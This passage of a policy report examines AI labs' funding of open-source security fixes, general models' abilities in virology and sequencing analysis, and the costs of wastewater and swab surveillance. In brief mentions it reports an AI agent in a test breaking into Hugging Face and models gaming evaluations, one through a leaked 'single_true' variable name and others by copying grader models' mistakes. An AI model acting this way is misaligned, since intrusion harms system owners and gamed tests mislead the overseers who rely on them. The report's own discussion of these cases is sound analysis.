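| Gold Eagle, the US government program | No new money | Existing federal staff and powers | Open-source projects and critical infrastructure |

The table leaves out what companies spend on their own code, which may be more than the cash gifts it lists. Within about a month, Glasswing's partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Repairing ten thousand flaws at $4,000 each would cost $40 million, ten times what Anthropic donated in cash. The partners had a strong incentive to pay for this work themselves, as the byproduct view predicts.

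Anthropic's $100 million in credits is a maximum, valued at retail prices. If the computing costs Anthropic half the retail price (an invented figure), the credits would cost the company at most $50 million. Anthropic said that once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens to use Mythos Preview, so the credits are partly a free trial, although a useful one.

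Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs complained to ReversingLabs that Anthropic had given $100 million in credits for finding flaws and only $4 million in cash for fixing them. At the example's prices, the credits would pay for scanning 5,000 projects the size of OpenBSD, and the cash would pay for repairing about 1,000 serious flaws. The comparison is a little unfair, since partners can also use credits to check findings and draft patches, and Anthropic separately pays outside firms to check its reports. But the credits can't pay maintainers for the time it takes to review the patches.

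In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF programs manage the money. Three weeks later, Anthropic said that its $4 million in donations included $2.5 million for the same two programs. This $2.5 million is probably part of the $12.5 million. GitHub belongs to Microsoft and DeepMind to Google, so the donors are five companies, and five gifts of $2.5 million would make $12.5 million. AWS did give $2.5 million. If Anthropic's $2.5 million was counted in both announcements, they total $14 million in cash, not $16.5 million.

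That is still a big increase for this field. By March, Alpha-Omega had made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million, an average of a little under $300,000 each. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, warned in the same announcement that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem and that overworked maintainers need help processing reports.

OpenAI's $1 billion commitment is the largest from an AI laboratory, but most of it is not for open source. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the program will start with American water utilities, grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and nonprofits. Open-source maintainers may also request credits, but OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applying does not guarantee funding or access.

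It is unclear how much of the $1 billion will pay for people. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* lists training and technical assistance alongside the subsidized access but gives no separate figures. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*, the company wants defenders to use the $1 billion of access within six months. That works out to about $167 million a month, which is a lot for organizations short of security staff. A water utility rarely has the source code of the software it runs, so it may struggle to use its share without a lot of help. The amount defenders have used by March 2027 will be more informative than the amount OpenAI offered.

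IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell project deals with free riders by selling tested patches that only subscribers get, made for the versions of open-source packages they run. Eleven large banks and payment companies were among the first to work with the project, and at its commercial launch Red Hat offered more than 6,500 repaired packages. Red Hat also promises to share fixes with the original projects, so the banks' subscriptions could pay for repairs that protect hospitals and schools too.

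It is unclear how much of the $5 billion commitment is new spending. IBM and Red Hat say that more than 20,000 engineers support Lightwell. If all of them worked on it full time at $200,000 a year, their pay alone would use up $5 billion within 15 months. More likely, many of them already work for the two companies and will work on Lightwell only part of the time, so much of the commitment may not be new money. The public benefit also depends on which packages the customers use.

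**Akrites and Gold Eagle.** Poireault counted at least five industry projects announced within two months, including Lightwell. Akrites is the one most clearly aimed at shared code. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it in June with members including AWS, Anthropic, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and OpenAI. It has a shared team to receive reports, coordinate repairs and send fixes back to the original projects. If an important package has no active maintainer, Akrites will act as its "maintainer of last resort". That would fill one of the worst gaps in the current system, where no one acts on reports sent to abandoned projects.

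Akrites' members have pledged engineers and money, and its seed funding comes from Alpha-Omega, so some of its funding may be part of the same $12.5 million. It was due to start taking reports in September (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*). Pat Opet, JPMorganChase's security chief, wants Akrites to measure its success by how many systems install a patch, not by how many patches it publishes. That standard is sensible, but the PHP case suggests it will be hard to meet.

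Gold Eagle has a similar purpose, but the White House said it would run on "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government," so its staff will have to do this work alongside their other duties. Governments have paid for narrower projects, such as DARPA's contest and the German-funded audit of PHP.

An earlier round of pledges gives some reason for caution about the new ones. In 2022, six companies promised over $30 million toward a plan for open-source security, according to OpenSSF's *10-Point Open Source and Software Supply Chain Security Mobilization Plan Released*. OpenSSF's members also said in an informal poll that they were already spending over $110 million and employing nearly a hundred people to secure open-source software. Four years later, the OpenSSL team and many others still had far too few people to handle the reports they received.

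### A proposed $1 billion fund

Jen Easterly, who used to run the US government's cybersecurity agency and now heads the security conference company RSAC, thinks the existing programs are much too small. ReversingLabs describes Easterly's proposal for a $1 billion "Great Refactor Fund", which the United States and its allies would set up with AI companies as the main contributors. By the end of 2028 it would:

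- map and test one billion lines of important open-source code;
- strengthen the 250 million lines that pose the greatest risk;
- rewrite, mathematically verify or continuously protect at least 100 million lines.

The fund would also pay maintainers, reviewers and security engineers directly. Easterly argues that Lightwell and similar services will mainly help those who can pay, and that security "cannot become only a premium enterprise service". The proposal extends a 2025 plan by the researchers Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry to have AI translate about 100 million lines of C and C++ into Rust by 2030.

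One billion dollars is about 28 times the cost of scanning and repairing 1,000 projects in the example above, so a fund of that size only makes sense if more ambitious work, such as rewriting code, is worth doing. The fund could afford to have the rewritten code reviewed, but finding qualified reviewers would be harder. If a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, checking 100 million rewritten lines takes 500,000 hours and costs $50 million at $100 an hour. Finishing in two years would take about 125 full-time reviewers who understand the old programs well enough to judge the new ones, and many of the best-qualified people are maintainers who are already overwhelmed.

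Mapping the code may be difficult too. Calderone, who supports the general idea, notes that programming languages use incompatible systems for tracking components, and that any map of them starts going out of date almost immediately. Ronald Lewis of the security company Black Duck objects on more basic grounds that if AI finds doubtful flaws and other AI fixes them, the fixes may contain new flaws for the next round of AI to find. That could happen without good tests and human review, which is an argument for spending a large part of the fund on both.

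### Does money make projects safer?

The best-known attempt to measure this is the Atlantic Council study, which covered the 1,000 most popular packages in each of two large collections, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. One automated tool searched for signs of funding from six sources, including GitHub Sponsors, Open Collective (a donation platform) and Tidelift (a company that pays maintainers). Another tool, OpenSSF's Scorecard, rated each project's security practices from 0 to 10, using checks such as whether the project tests its code automatically, reviews changes and fixes known vulnerabilities.

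DFRLab found a qualified link between funding and the security of open-source projects. Funded Python projects had higher security scores with every type of funding, by about one point or more for Tidelift, Open Collective and GitHub sponsorship of a whole organization. Results for npm projects were mixed. Open Collective and organizational sponsorship were associated with better scores, but some other types of funding made no apparent difference, and funded projects were, surprisingly, less likely to use tools that keep their components up to date. Projects with several funders tended to do best.

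The study can't show that funding caused the good practices, because well-run projects may be better at attracting donors. It also recorded only whether a project had each type of funding, not how much it received, so it can't show whether $50,000 does more than $5,000. A project with a high Scorecard rating can still have many flaws, and a paid audit that removed twenty vulnerabilities might not change its score.

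An earlier Tidelift report, from 2023, gives a better idea of cause and effect. The company paid 26 projects to improve particular parts of their Scorecard rating and tracked them for 20 months. Their scores rose steadily, while those of other projects stayed flat or fell. But Tidelift was evaluating its own program, and the increase is not very surprising, since the maintainers were paid to raise their scores. More usefully, the report found that 55% of the maintainers were neutral about continuing the work or unlikely to continue without the payments, so a single grant may buy only a temporary improvement.

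The evidence from 2026 comes from individual cases, but it measures repairs rather than practices. Maintainers fixed a much larger share of the flaws in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot, where paid experts prepared each report, than of those Anthropic reported. PHP's 2024 audit shows that paying to find a problem can achieve little until somebody fixes it. These cases suggest that the kind of spending matters a great deal, though the projects that got help were not chosen at random.

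A funder could now run a much better test of whether money speeds up repairs. DFRLab suggested giving money to projects at random and, separately, measuring how long they take to fix known flaws. Combining the two would have been slow in 2024, because most projects received few serious reports. Now hundreds of projects are getting dated reports from the same scanners. A fund that cannot support every qualified applicant could choose among them by lottery and, within a year, compare repair times between funded and unfunded projects.

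### What the laboratories' support implies

Supporters of the byproduct view could reasonably cite the laboratories' programs as evidence. The companies that build general models are giving defenders access to them, paying for some of the repairs and joining coalitions, without a charity or government making them do so. They also have lasting commercial reasons to do this, since free credits attract future customers and a company whose models cause a disaster will find it harder to sell the next one. If building powerful models reliably creates pressure to pay for defense, then the funding is also a byproduct of building them.

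OpenAI's announcement fits that account. It came on September 3, the day the company unveiled GPT-6 Astra, and weeks after the public learned that the agent that broke into Hugging Face in July was an OpenAI agent running in a test. OpenAI and Anthropic were also both preparing to sell shares to the public. Support that depends on public scrutiny may disappear when the scrutiny does. OpenAI's credits are meant to last six months, while much open-source code has been in use for decades.

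The programs are also dedicated funding in the ordinary sense, because the companies are spending money to protect systems they don't own. They would have little reason to do so if they thought releasing a good model was enough. Anthropic, which would profit from saying its models had solved the problem, wrote in May that the difficulty had moved from finding vulnerabilities to checking, disclosing and patching them.

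AI companies readily give away computing credits, which cost them less than the listed price and promote their products. They have given far less money for maintainers' time, which has neither advantage. The byproduct view is therefore fairly convincing about scanning and much less so about repair. At the example's prices, a charity with $1 million could pay for 50 scans the size of OpenBSD's, which an AI company might have donated anyway, or for the repair of 250 serious flaws that have probably already been reported but not fixed.

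## What general models can and cannot do in pathogen analysis

Looking for a dangerous virus in a sample is a little like looking for a flaw in code, since both involve searching a huge amount of text for something that shouldn't be there. A sequencing machine turns the genetic material in a sample into short strings of letters called reads. Analysts then have several jobs:

- identify the organisms in the sample, mostly by comparing the reads with databases of known sequences;
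- notice a sequence that matches nothing known, or one that combines parts in a way that suggests engineering;
- predict what a new pathogen can do, such as which animals it can infect and whether it can get past people's existing immunity (immune escape);
- suggest which parts of the pathogen a vaccine or drug should target;
- interpret outbreak data, for example to estimate how fast cases are growing.

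General models are already good at jobs that rely on published knowledge and programming, but much worse at predicting how an unfamiliar pathogen will behave.

### Virology questions

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the Center for AI Safety introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Each question describes a problem in a virology laboratory, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. The 36 expert virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%.

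The best general models now score more than twice that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 55.8% on a 322-question version of the test. SecureBio measured 57.8% after excluding questions the model refused to answer. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% when Anthropic tested it. But Mythos Preview had already reached 57% in the spring, so either the models have stopped improving at these questions or the test is close to its ceiling.

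A high score suggests that a model could help a public health laboratory work out why a test keeps failing. It doesn't show that the model could find a new virus in sewage, because each question already supplies the relevant facts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another AI model, describes the benchmark as a measure of practical virology knowledge that excludes explicitly hazardous material.

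### Investigating raw data

BioMysteryBench is closer to an analyst's job. Anthropic built it to test whether an AI agent can use unprocessed biological data to answer a question with a known answer, such as which virus infected a sample. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, the agent can run code and install standard software. The card separates the problems that human experts solved from those that none of them solved. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* reports 23 problems in the unsolved group.

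The table shows results from September.

| Model | Problems that experts solved | Problems that no expert solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.4% | 51.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.1% | 28.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.6% | 32.9% |

Small differences between scores mean little, since Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5 on the expert-solved problems was 83.9% in June and 90.1% in September for the same model. Results on the hardest problems were also less reliable, at least in the spring. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Releases BioMysteryBench To Evaluate AI Capabilities In Bioinformatics Research* reports that the best models usually solved an expert-solvable problem in all five attempts or in none, while many of their successes on the harder problems came in only one or two of five attempts. A health agency whose agent names the right virus in two of five attempts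 would still have to determine which answers were correct.

These investigations are cheap. On Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), an independent leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first in November with 81.1%, at $2.95 and 18 minutes per problem. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 79.6% at $0.37 per problem.

Larger jobs cost more but are still affordable. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the raw data behind published studies and compared their results with the originals. The average task took 6.8 hours and cost $43, and the longest attempts ran for 24 hours and cost $525. The highest-scoring agents also cost less than weaker ones. However, the agents received guidance on methods, so someone who knew the field had already done part of the planning. The models also varied widely in how well they handled large amounts of data and long sequences of steps.

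Interpreting outbreak data takes similar skills, because it is mostly statistics and programming. The main difficulty is often late or incomplete case reports, which a better model can't fix.

### Reading genetic sequences directly

General models do much worse when they have to read DNA themselves. *GenomeQA* (Long, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 5,200 questions about raw sequences. Some asked whether a 1,000-letter fragment came from a virus, a bacterium or similar microbe, or a more complex organism. Across all tasks, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, correctly answered 66% of the questions with two options (guessing would get 50%) and 61% of those with four (guessing would get 25%).

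The models did relatively well at telling broad groups of organisms apart. They relied on simple clues, such as how often the letters G and C appear, and sometimes lost track of the exact letters. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

Even a much more accurate general model would be a poor choice for reading a whole sample. Suppose a sewage sample yields 100 million reads, and each takes 100 tokens to process (both figures are invented). At Anthropic's price of $8 per million input tokens for Mythos 5.2, processing the sample would cost $80,000. If the model wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless reads, it would also raise about 100,000 false alarms. A better approach is for the model to run ordinary matching software on the reads and then investigate any the software can't identify.

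Models trained on genetic sequences could help with that unexplained remainder. *METAGENE-1* (2025) presents a 7-billion-parameter model, small by the standards of general models, trained on more than 1.5 trillion letters of DNA and RNA from wastewater. It was made for pandemic monitoring, and its training data resemble what a monitoring program collects. In principle, such a model can flag sequences that are unusual in sewage. But sewage is full of harmless microbes that nobody has catalogued, so an unusual sequence is only a reason to look more closely.

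The nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2 in 2025, after training it on DNA from all the main branches of life. To make misuse harder, they left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants. So by default, Evo 2 is weak on the viruses that matter most to biodefense, though it can still help with bacteria and the viruses that attack them. A health agency that wanted to use it on a new human virus would have to train it further on viruses that infect eukaryotes, then keep the retrained model away from people who might misuse it.

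Training a language model on biological data can greatly improve its performance, though not on every task. *TheBioCollection* (2026) compares a model before and after such training. The share of completely correct answers rose from 13% to 100% when the task was to locate splice sites, the places where cells cut and rejoin genetic messages. It rose only from 0% to 8% for locating stretches of DNA that are open to the cell's machinery. Long and colleagues note that models built for DNA also perform strongly but usually need further adaptation for each task.

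### Predicting what a virus will do

General models have beaten a specialized model on at least one prediction task. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, gave Anthropic 1,000 variants of the protein shell of a harmless virus, and the AI models had to predict which shells would assemble properly. Every Claude model from Sonnet 4.6 onward beat ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences, even with no protein model to consult and no examples to learn from. Because the data were unpublished, the models could not have memorized the answers. But ESM-2 dates from 2022 and Anthropic used it in the simplest way, so a specialist with a newer protein model might well have done better.

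OpenAI ran a similar test, also from Dyno, but gave GPT-6 Astra 5,000 labeled examples and an ESM model's numerical summaries of the sequences. Astra scored 0.528, where 1 is a perfect ranking, while a simple method using ESM-2 scored 0.288. The extra help makes the comparison unfair, but Astra, a general model, did get more out of a specialized model than the simple method did.

Astra did much worse on OpenAI's other prediction and design tests:

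| Task | GPT-6 Astra's score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Predict which mammals' cells three bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.42 | OpenAI's threshold: 0.75 |
| Predict the next mutations in bacterial viruses and their hosts' DNA (lower is better) | 13.13 | OpenAI's threshold: 9.40 |
| Pick the one protein design in five that binds its target | 0% | OpenAI's former threshold: 30% |
| Design DNA that a given protein will bind | Won 11% of 550 contests | Opponent: Ledidi, a free specialized tool |

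OpenAI chose the thresholds to identify models that might help design dangerous pathogens, so low scores suggest a lower risk of misuse. They also suggest that the models are less able to help defenders, who want to make some of the same predictions.

The coronavirus test is the most relevant to an outbreak, because a health agency that found a new bat virus would want to know which animals it could infect. The test used unpublished measurements of three newly studied viruses and versions of the cell-surface protein ACE2 from 35 mammals. Astra did no better on the test than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.43.

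In the mutation test, Astra could use models from the ESM and Evo families, along with Boltz, which predicts protein structures. The viruses missing from Evo's training data can't explain the poor result, because this experiment used viruses that infect bacteria. However, the threshold was demanding because it drew partly on a statistical method that used data from other runs of the experiment, which Astra apparently did not have. The test is also only a rough guide to immune escape in people, which none of these tests measured directly.

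The protein test also shows a weakness in specialized models. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, had rated all five candidates in each problem as likely to bind, but only one bound in the laboratory. Astra never identified that candidate, and GPT-5.6 Sol identified it 7.6% of the time. Someone who knew that exactly one candidate worked would be right 20% of the time by guessing at random. OpenAI has retired the test, partly because a variable name containing "single_true" revealed to some unfinished versions of its model that only one candidate worked.

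### Planning a defense against a crop disease

General models did better in a realistic defensive exercise. Anthropic had teams plan a defense against an imaginary engineered version of rice blast, a fungus that attacks rice. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours. Three teams had plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. With Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams outscored all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

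Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Seven of the nine participants who answered thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

These results suggest that a general model can make up for much of a team's missing expertise, which would help a country with few specialists. But the teams were small, no team worked without AI for comparison, and nobody tried the plans on real plants. The specialists also noticed that some of the resistance genes might interfere with one another, a possibility missing from the model's output.

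Other biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 found mistakes that a non-expert could easily miss. The model presented guesses as firm numbers, sometimes misreported what a paper had found, and gave optimistic plans until somebody challenged them. It also rarely came up with new ideas. In an outbreak, a health agency without specialists would benefit most from such a model but be least able to catch its errors.

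### When the check is an experiment

A crash confirms a memory flaw within seconds, but testing whether a new virus can infect human cells or escape a vaccine requires laboratory work, which usually takes days or weeks. Whether the virus spreads easily between people may become clear only as cases accumulate. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs. If each run had needed a week of laboratory work to check, one after another, the search would have taken about 19 years.

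Slow checks also make it harder to measure progress. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not test Mythos 5's biological designs before launch, so it doesn't know whether they would work. OpenAI dropped a DNA design test scored by other AI models because a model could raise its score by imitating those models' mistakes without getting better at biology. OpenAI now relies more on unpublished laboratory measurements, which have to be made before they can be used in a test.

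Some biological claims are quick to check. If a model identifies a known virus in a sample, a laboratory can often confirm the result within hours using an existing test. General models are therefore most useful for identifying known pathogens, for which data and tests already exist. They are least useful for new viruses, although health agencies would most want help with those.

### A weaker case for free defense

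The byproduct view is partly right about biology. AI companies want to sell models to drug developers and other scientists, and the same models can answer virology questions and analyze sequencing data cheaply. A grant to build a general assistant for outbreak analysts would probably duplicate what the companies are already making, although their safeguards require some defenders to get special approval to use these models.

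The argument that general models will supply defense without dedicated funding is weaker for new pathogens than for software. When a model searches for software bugs, a crash quickly shows that it has found one. Companies have no check that easy for training a model to predict immune escape or which animals a virus can infect. Progress in general models will still help, but it can't replace measurements that nobody has made.

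Specialized models may become cheaper to build. SecureBio asked agents to recreate biological AI models from the papers describing them. A version of GPT-6 Astra without its usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance across six tasks, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If this improvement continues, funding a new specialized model may soon provide little more than a few months' head start. Paying a laboratory to measure how mutations in a dangerous family of viruses affect immunity would be a safer investment, because every later model, general or specialized, could be trained on the results.

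## The samples and data that biodefense needs

Before a laboratory can measure how a new virus behaves, somebody has to notice that it exists. AI can help with this only if the virus has left a trace in the data. Suppose 500 people in a city catch a new virus, and nobody tests their sewage, swabs their noses or records their symptoms. Every database would look the same as if those people were healthy, so even a perfect model couldn't detect the outbreak.

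Data that isn't genetic can also reveal an outbreak. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) models three ways to notice an outbreak without knowing its cause: reports of symptoms, data from wearable devices and environmental samples. Environmental sampling was fastest and wearables came second, although both lost their advantage when the pathogen was highly transmissible. All three methods require people to collect data routinely, long before anyone suspects an outbreak.

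Biodefense also needs enough samples. If one person in 1,000 is infected, a pool of 300 nasal swabs has a 26% chance of including a swab from an infected person. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 swabs, and better software can't change either number.

### From a sewer, an aircraft or a nose to an alert

At a sewage treatment plant, an automatic sampler typically collects a little wastewater at a time over 24 hours. Staff send the mixture to a laboratory, where technicians concentrate the viruses, extract their genetic material and prepare it for a sequencing machine. Software compares the resulting reads with known sequences and flags suspicious ones for review. If reviewers confirm a flag, the laboratory tells the local health department.

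CASPER, an American network that sequences wastewater without choosing in advance which viruses to look for, produces about a billion read pairs per sample, according to *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026). (A read pair is two readings of the same fragment, one from each end, and counts as one read.) Sequencing that much costs roughly $900 for large orders, based on dividing the yearly costs by the number of reads in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues).

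Most of that money goes to sequencing bacteria. Only about 1 in 10,000 of CASPER's reads come from human viruses, partly because so many bacteria live in the sewer pipes (McLaren, 2026, *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*). A billion reads therefore include about 100,000 from all human viruses combined.

As of March 2026, the CASPER network's fastest time from sample to warning was seven days. A partner collected wastewater on March 9, and the network told a local health agency on March 16 that the sample contained measles, according to SecureBio (2026), which runs much of the project. A more typical time was 14 days.

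Aircraft wastewater is a richer source of human viruses than city wastewater. Airports pump waste from many planes through a machine called a triturator before it enters the sewer, so a sampler attached to the machine can cover a day's incoming flights. McLaren's team compared samples from Boston's airport with samples from the city's treatment plant, and human viruses typically made up about 13 times as large a share of the reads in the airport samples. For a virus like SARS-CoV-2 that has infected one person in 1,000, McLaren estimates that the sequencing needed for detection costs about $1,000 with city wastewater and $75 with aircraft wastewater. The comparison covered only four days at one airport. Aircraft samples also contain waste from far fewer people, so they are more likely to miss a rare infection.

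Nasal swabs give the strongest signal for respiratory viruses. SecureBio's staff ask people in public places around Boston to swab their own noses, then sequence the swabs in pools. They had collected more than 16,000 swabs by March 2026. SecureBio's *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pooled Swab Sampling for Pathogen Early Detection* estimates that this approach could be 10 to 100 times as sensitive as wastewater for a virus like SARS-CoV-2. But staff have to collect the swabs in person. Swabs also contain a lot of human genetic material, and Sanderson, Dingle and colleagues' *Clinical validation of an optimised metagenomic nanopore sequencing method* lists this and cost as barriers to sequencing them on a large scale.

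| Sample | People covered | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| City wastewater | Everyone connected to the sewer | Usually 14 days from sample to alert, 7 at best | Very few reads come from human viruses |
| Aircraft wastewater | Long-distance travelers | Under 48 hours from sample to data with suitable equipment | Far fewer people per sample |
| Pooled nasal swabs | Volunteers in public places | Under 24 hours from sample to data with suitable equipment | Staff have to collect every swab |
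| Hospital samples | Patients with respiratory illness | Median of 6.7 hours at a London hospital | People are already sick enough to seek care |

The estimates of 24 and 48 hours come from Grimm's 2025 proposal for a national system, *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, and the London figure comes from MLO's *Rapid sequencing workflows deliver comprehensive respiratory pathogens results, faster*. These figures leave out the time a sample spends in a truck or waiting for a machine, which accounts for much of the difference between two days and 14 days.

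### How many reads it takes

The number of reads that a pathogen contributes to a sample depends on three quantities:

expected pathogen reads = total reads × share of reads per infected fraction × infected fraction

With *k* for the pathogen reads needed to raise an alarm, *b* for the share per infected fraction and *p* for the infected fraction, the total reads needed are:

N = k ÷ (b × p)

The hardest quantity to estimate is *b*. Grimm and colleagues estimated it by combining sequencing data from four earlier wastewater studies with estimates of how many local people had each of 11 viruses. In one Californian study's data, SARS-CoV-2 made up about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ of the reads when 1% of people caught it in a week. Dividing that share by 0.01 gives *b* = 2.4 × 10⁻⁵.

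Suppose a health agency wants to detect a similar virus by the time one person in 1,000 has caught it, and needs 100 reads to be confident. Then:

N = 100 ÷ (0.000024 × 0.001) ≈ 4.2 billion reads a week

Here *p* is the share of people infected so far, because pathogen reads add up from week to week. At $900 per billion reads, sequencing for one site costs about $3,800 a week, or $200,000 a year.

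The number of reads needed depends heavily on *b*. In data from an Ohio study, SARS-CoV-2's share of the reads was more than 600 times lower at the same infection rate. The agency would then need 2.6 trillion reads a week, over twice what CASPER produced in its first two years.

Grimm and colleagues also estimated a site's yearly costs under several conditions, with the alarm set at 100 reads in each. "Enriched" means the laboratory used chemical probes to pull out the genetic material of about 40 known respiratory viruses before sequencing.

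| Type of virus and method | Infected before detection | First California study | Second California study | Ohio study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norovirus, not enriched | 1% | $86,800 | $52,200 | $141,000 |
| Norovirus, not enriched | 0.01% | $144,000 | $141,000 | $5.9 million |
| SARS-CoV-2, not enriched | 1% | $144,000 | $271,000 | $11.8 million |
| SARS-CoV-2, not enriched | 0.01% | $2.0 million | $7.9 million | over $1 billion |
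| SARS-CoV-2, enriched | 1% | $69,100 | $101,000 | not tested |
| SARS-CoV-2, enriched | 0.01% | $69,100 | $287,000 | not tested |

Norovirus is cheap to detect in sewage because it spreads through feces and infected people shed a lot of it. Enrichment with probes makes SARS-CoV-2 cheap to detect too, but the probes only catch viruses that resemble the ones they were designed for. A health agency that relied on them could save millions of dollars but miss an unfamiliar virus, which is the kind it most needs to find.

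The studies behind these estimates are small and date from 2015 to 2022, so the exact figures matter less than how widely they vary. Some of the variation comes from the sewers, where rainwater dilutes the samples and viruses decay over long distances. Laboratory methods probably account for much of the rest. Nobody has yet worked out how much each contributes.

### Where better analysis stops helping

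Better analysis lowers *k*, the number of pathogen reads needed for an alarm. If an AI model can recognize a dangerous virus from 10 reads instead of 100, the agency in the example needs only 420 million reads a week, at a cost of about $375, and it doesn't need a better machine or more samples.

But *k* can't fall indefinitely, because reads are drawn at random. If the agency sequences enough to expect one pathogen read, it has a 37% chance of getting none. To have a 95% chance of getting at least one, it has to sequence enough to expect three. Going from 100 reads to three cuts the sequencing about 33-fold, but even perfect analysis can't cut it further without missing more outbreaks.

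The limit comes sooner for an engineered virus. Someone might insert a harmful gene into a common virus, so that most of its reads look ordinary and only those that cross the join look strange. If the virus has 30,000 letters, about as many as SARS-CoV-2, and each read pair covers 300 of them, roughly one pair in 100 crosses a given join. If no pair crosses it, even a clever model can't detect the alteration. The chance of that is 37% with 100 pairs and 90% with ten.

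Savings also shrink once sequencing is cheap. The lowest cost in the table, $69,100 a year, is the same at both infection levels because it already covers only one run a week on a small machine. Someone still has to pay for that run and for collecting and shipping the sample.

Faster alerts can help as much as more sensitive detection. In SecureBio's swab model, an outbreak doubles every three days, as COVID-19 did at first. Such an outbreak grows about 25-fold in the 14 days that an alert has usually taken, but only doubles in three days. Cutting the delay to three days would therefore cut the number of infections at the time of the alert by a factor of about 13. To get the same benefit from more sequencing, the agency in the example would have to raise its spending from $200,000 a year to about $2.5 million.

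SecureBio is now trying to make that cut and expects most of the improvement to come from integration and operations rather than new research. It plans to speed up sample transport, automate laboratory preparation and rent more computing power when data arrive. A general model can write some of the software, but someone still has to transport the samples to Boston.

### Who samples, and who pays

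Between December 2023 and December 2025, CASPER sequenced 1,206 samples from 27 sites in nine states. The sites serve 13 million people, about 4% of the US population. By March 2026 the network had detected measles 21 times, including what appeared to be a single case among more than a million people. The March version of the CASPER paper also reports detecting West Nile virus, and H5N1 bird flu during the first outbreaks in dairy cattle.

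These detections show that sequencing can find rare viruses in sewage without targeting them specifically. The viruses were all known, though, so the detections are weaker evidence that CASPER would recognize a new one. SecureBio acknowledges that it doesn't know how many measles cases the network missed. In another project, described in a review on PREreview, the amount of SARS-CoV-2 in sequencing data from 78 weekly samples explained less than half of the variation in standard PCR measurements. This kind of sequencing seems better at identifying which viruses are present than at measuring their amounts.

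Charity pays for much of this work. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has been the main funder of SecureBio's part, and Inkfish, a private research organization, supports two of the partner laboratories. Federal contracts and local health departments pay for other parts. The OpenAI Foundation has added $17.2 million to work toward three-day alerts. SecureBio is also using that grant to sequence 80 billion read pairs a week and collect swabs in three more cities. A year of that sequencing would cost about $3.7 million at $900 per billion read pairs. SecureBio says the grant can't fund its evaluations of AI models, including OpenAI's, or restrict what SecureBio publishes.

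The US government samples far more people than CASPER but mostly looks for a fixed list of viruses. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs a national wastewater program that covers more than 100 million people. *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* reports that the program's sites submitted SARS-CoV-2 sequencing data from more than 86,000 samples in 2023 and 2024. The program helped track new variants, including one that turned up in several states within weeks of its discovery.

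A second CDC program tests international travelers and aircraft wastewater. According to SecureBio's *Piloting a promising approach to pathogen early warning*, the program's swab testing also relies on methods that detect only known pathogens. CBS News reported that the aircraft part operated at only four airports. That coverage is still limited, even though a few large airports receive a big share of international passengers.

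Targeted tests are a sensible choice for tracking a known virus. They are simple and, as the Center for Health Security (2026) at Johns Hopkins notes, have historically been cheaper and faster than metagenomic sequencing. But the designer has to choose the target beforehand, and even a known virus can change at that spot. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* recounts that in November 2020, British laboratories noticed that a widely used COVID-19 test was increasingly failing to find one of its three targets. The other two still worked, but a test with only that target might have missed the variant.

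Grimm argues that the CDC already has the samples it needs to look for unknown pathogens and lacks only the money to sequence them. The proposal would spend $80 million a year at the CDC, the same sum that Fist and colleagues later recommended:

- $44 million would pay for swabbing travelers at 20 airports, to detect a new respiratory virus before it had infected 0.015% of air travelers.
- $10 million would pay for sequencing aircraft wastewater at six airports, with detection before 0.04% were infected.
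- $26 million would pay for sequencing respiratory samples that had tested negative for every known cause.

The detection levels come from simulations. The author also worked for the project that is now part of SecureBio, which would be a strong candidate for such work. Still, $80 million is small compared with the cost of a pandemic that spreads undetected for a few extra weeks.

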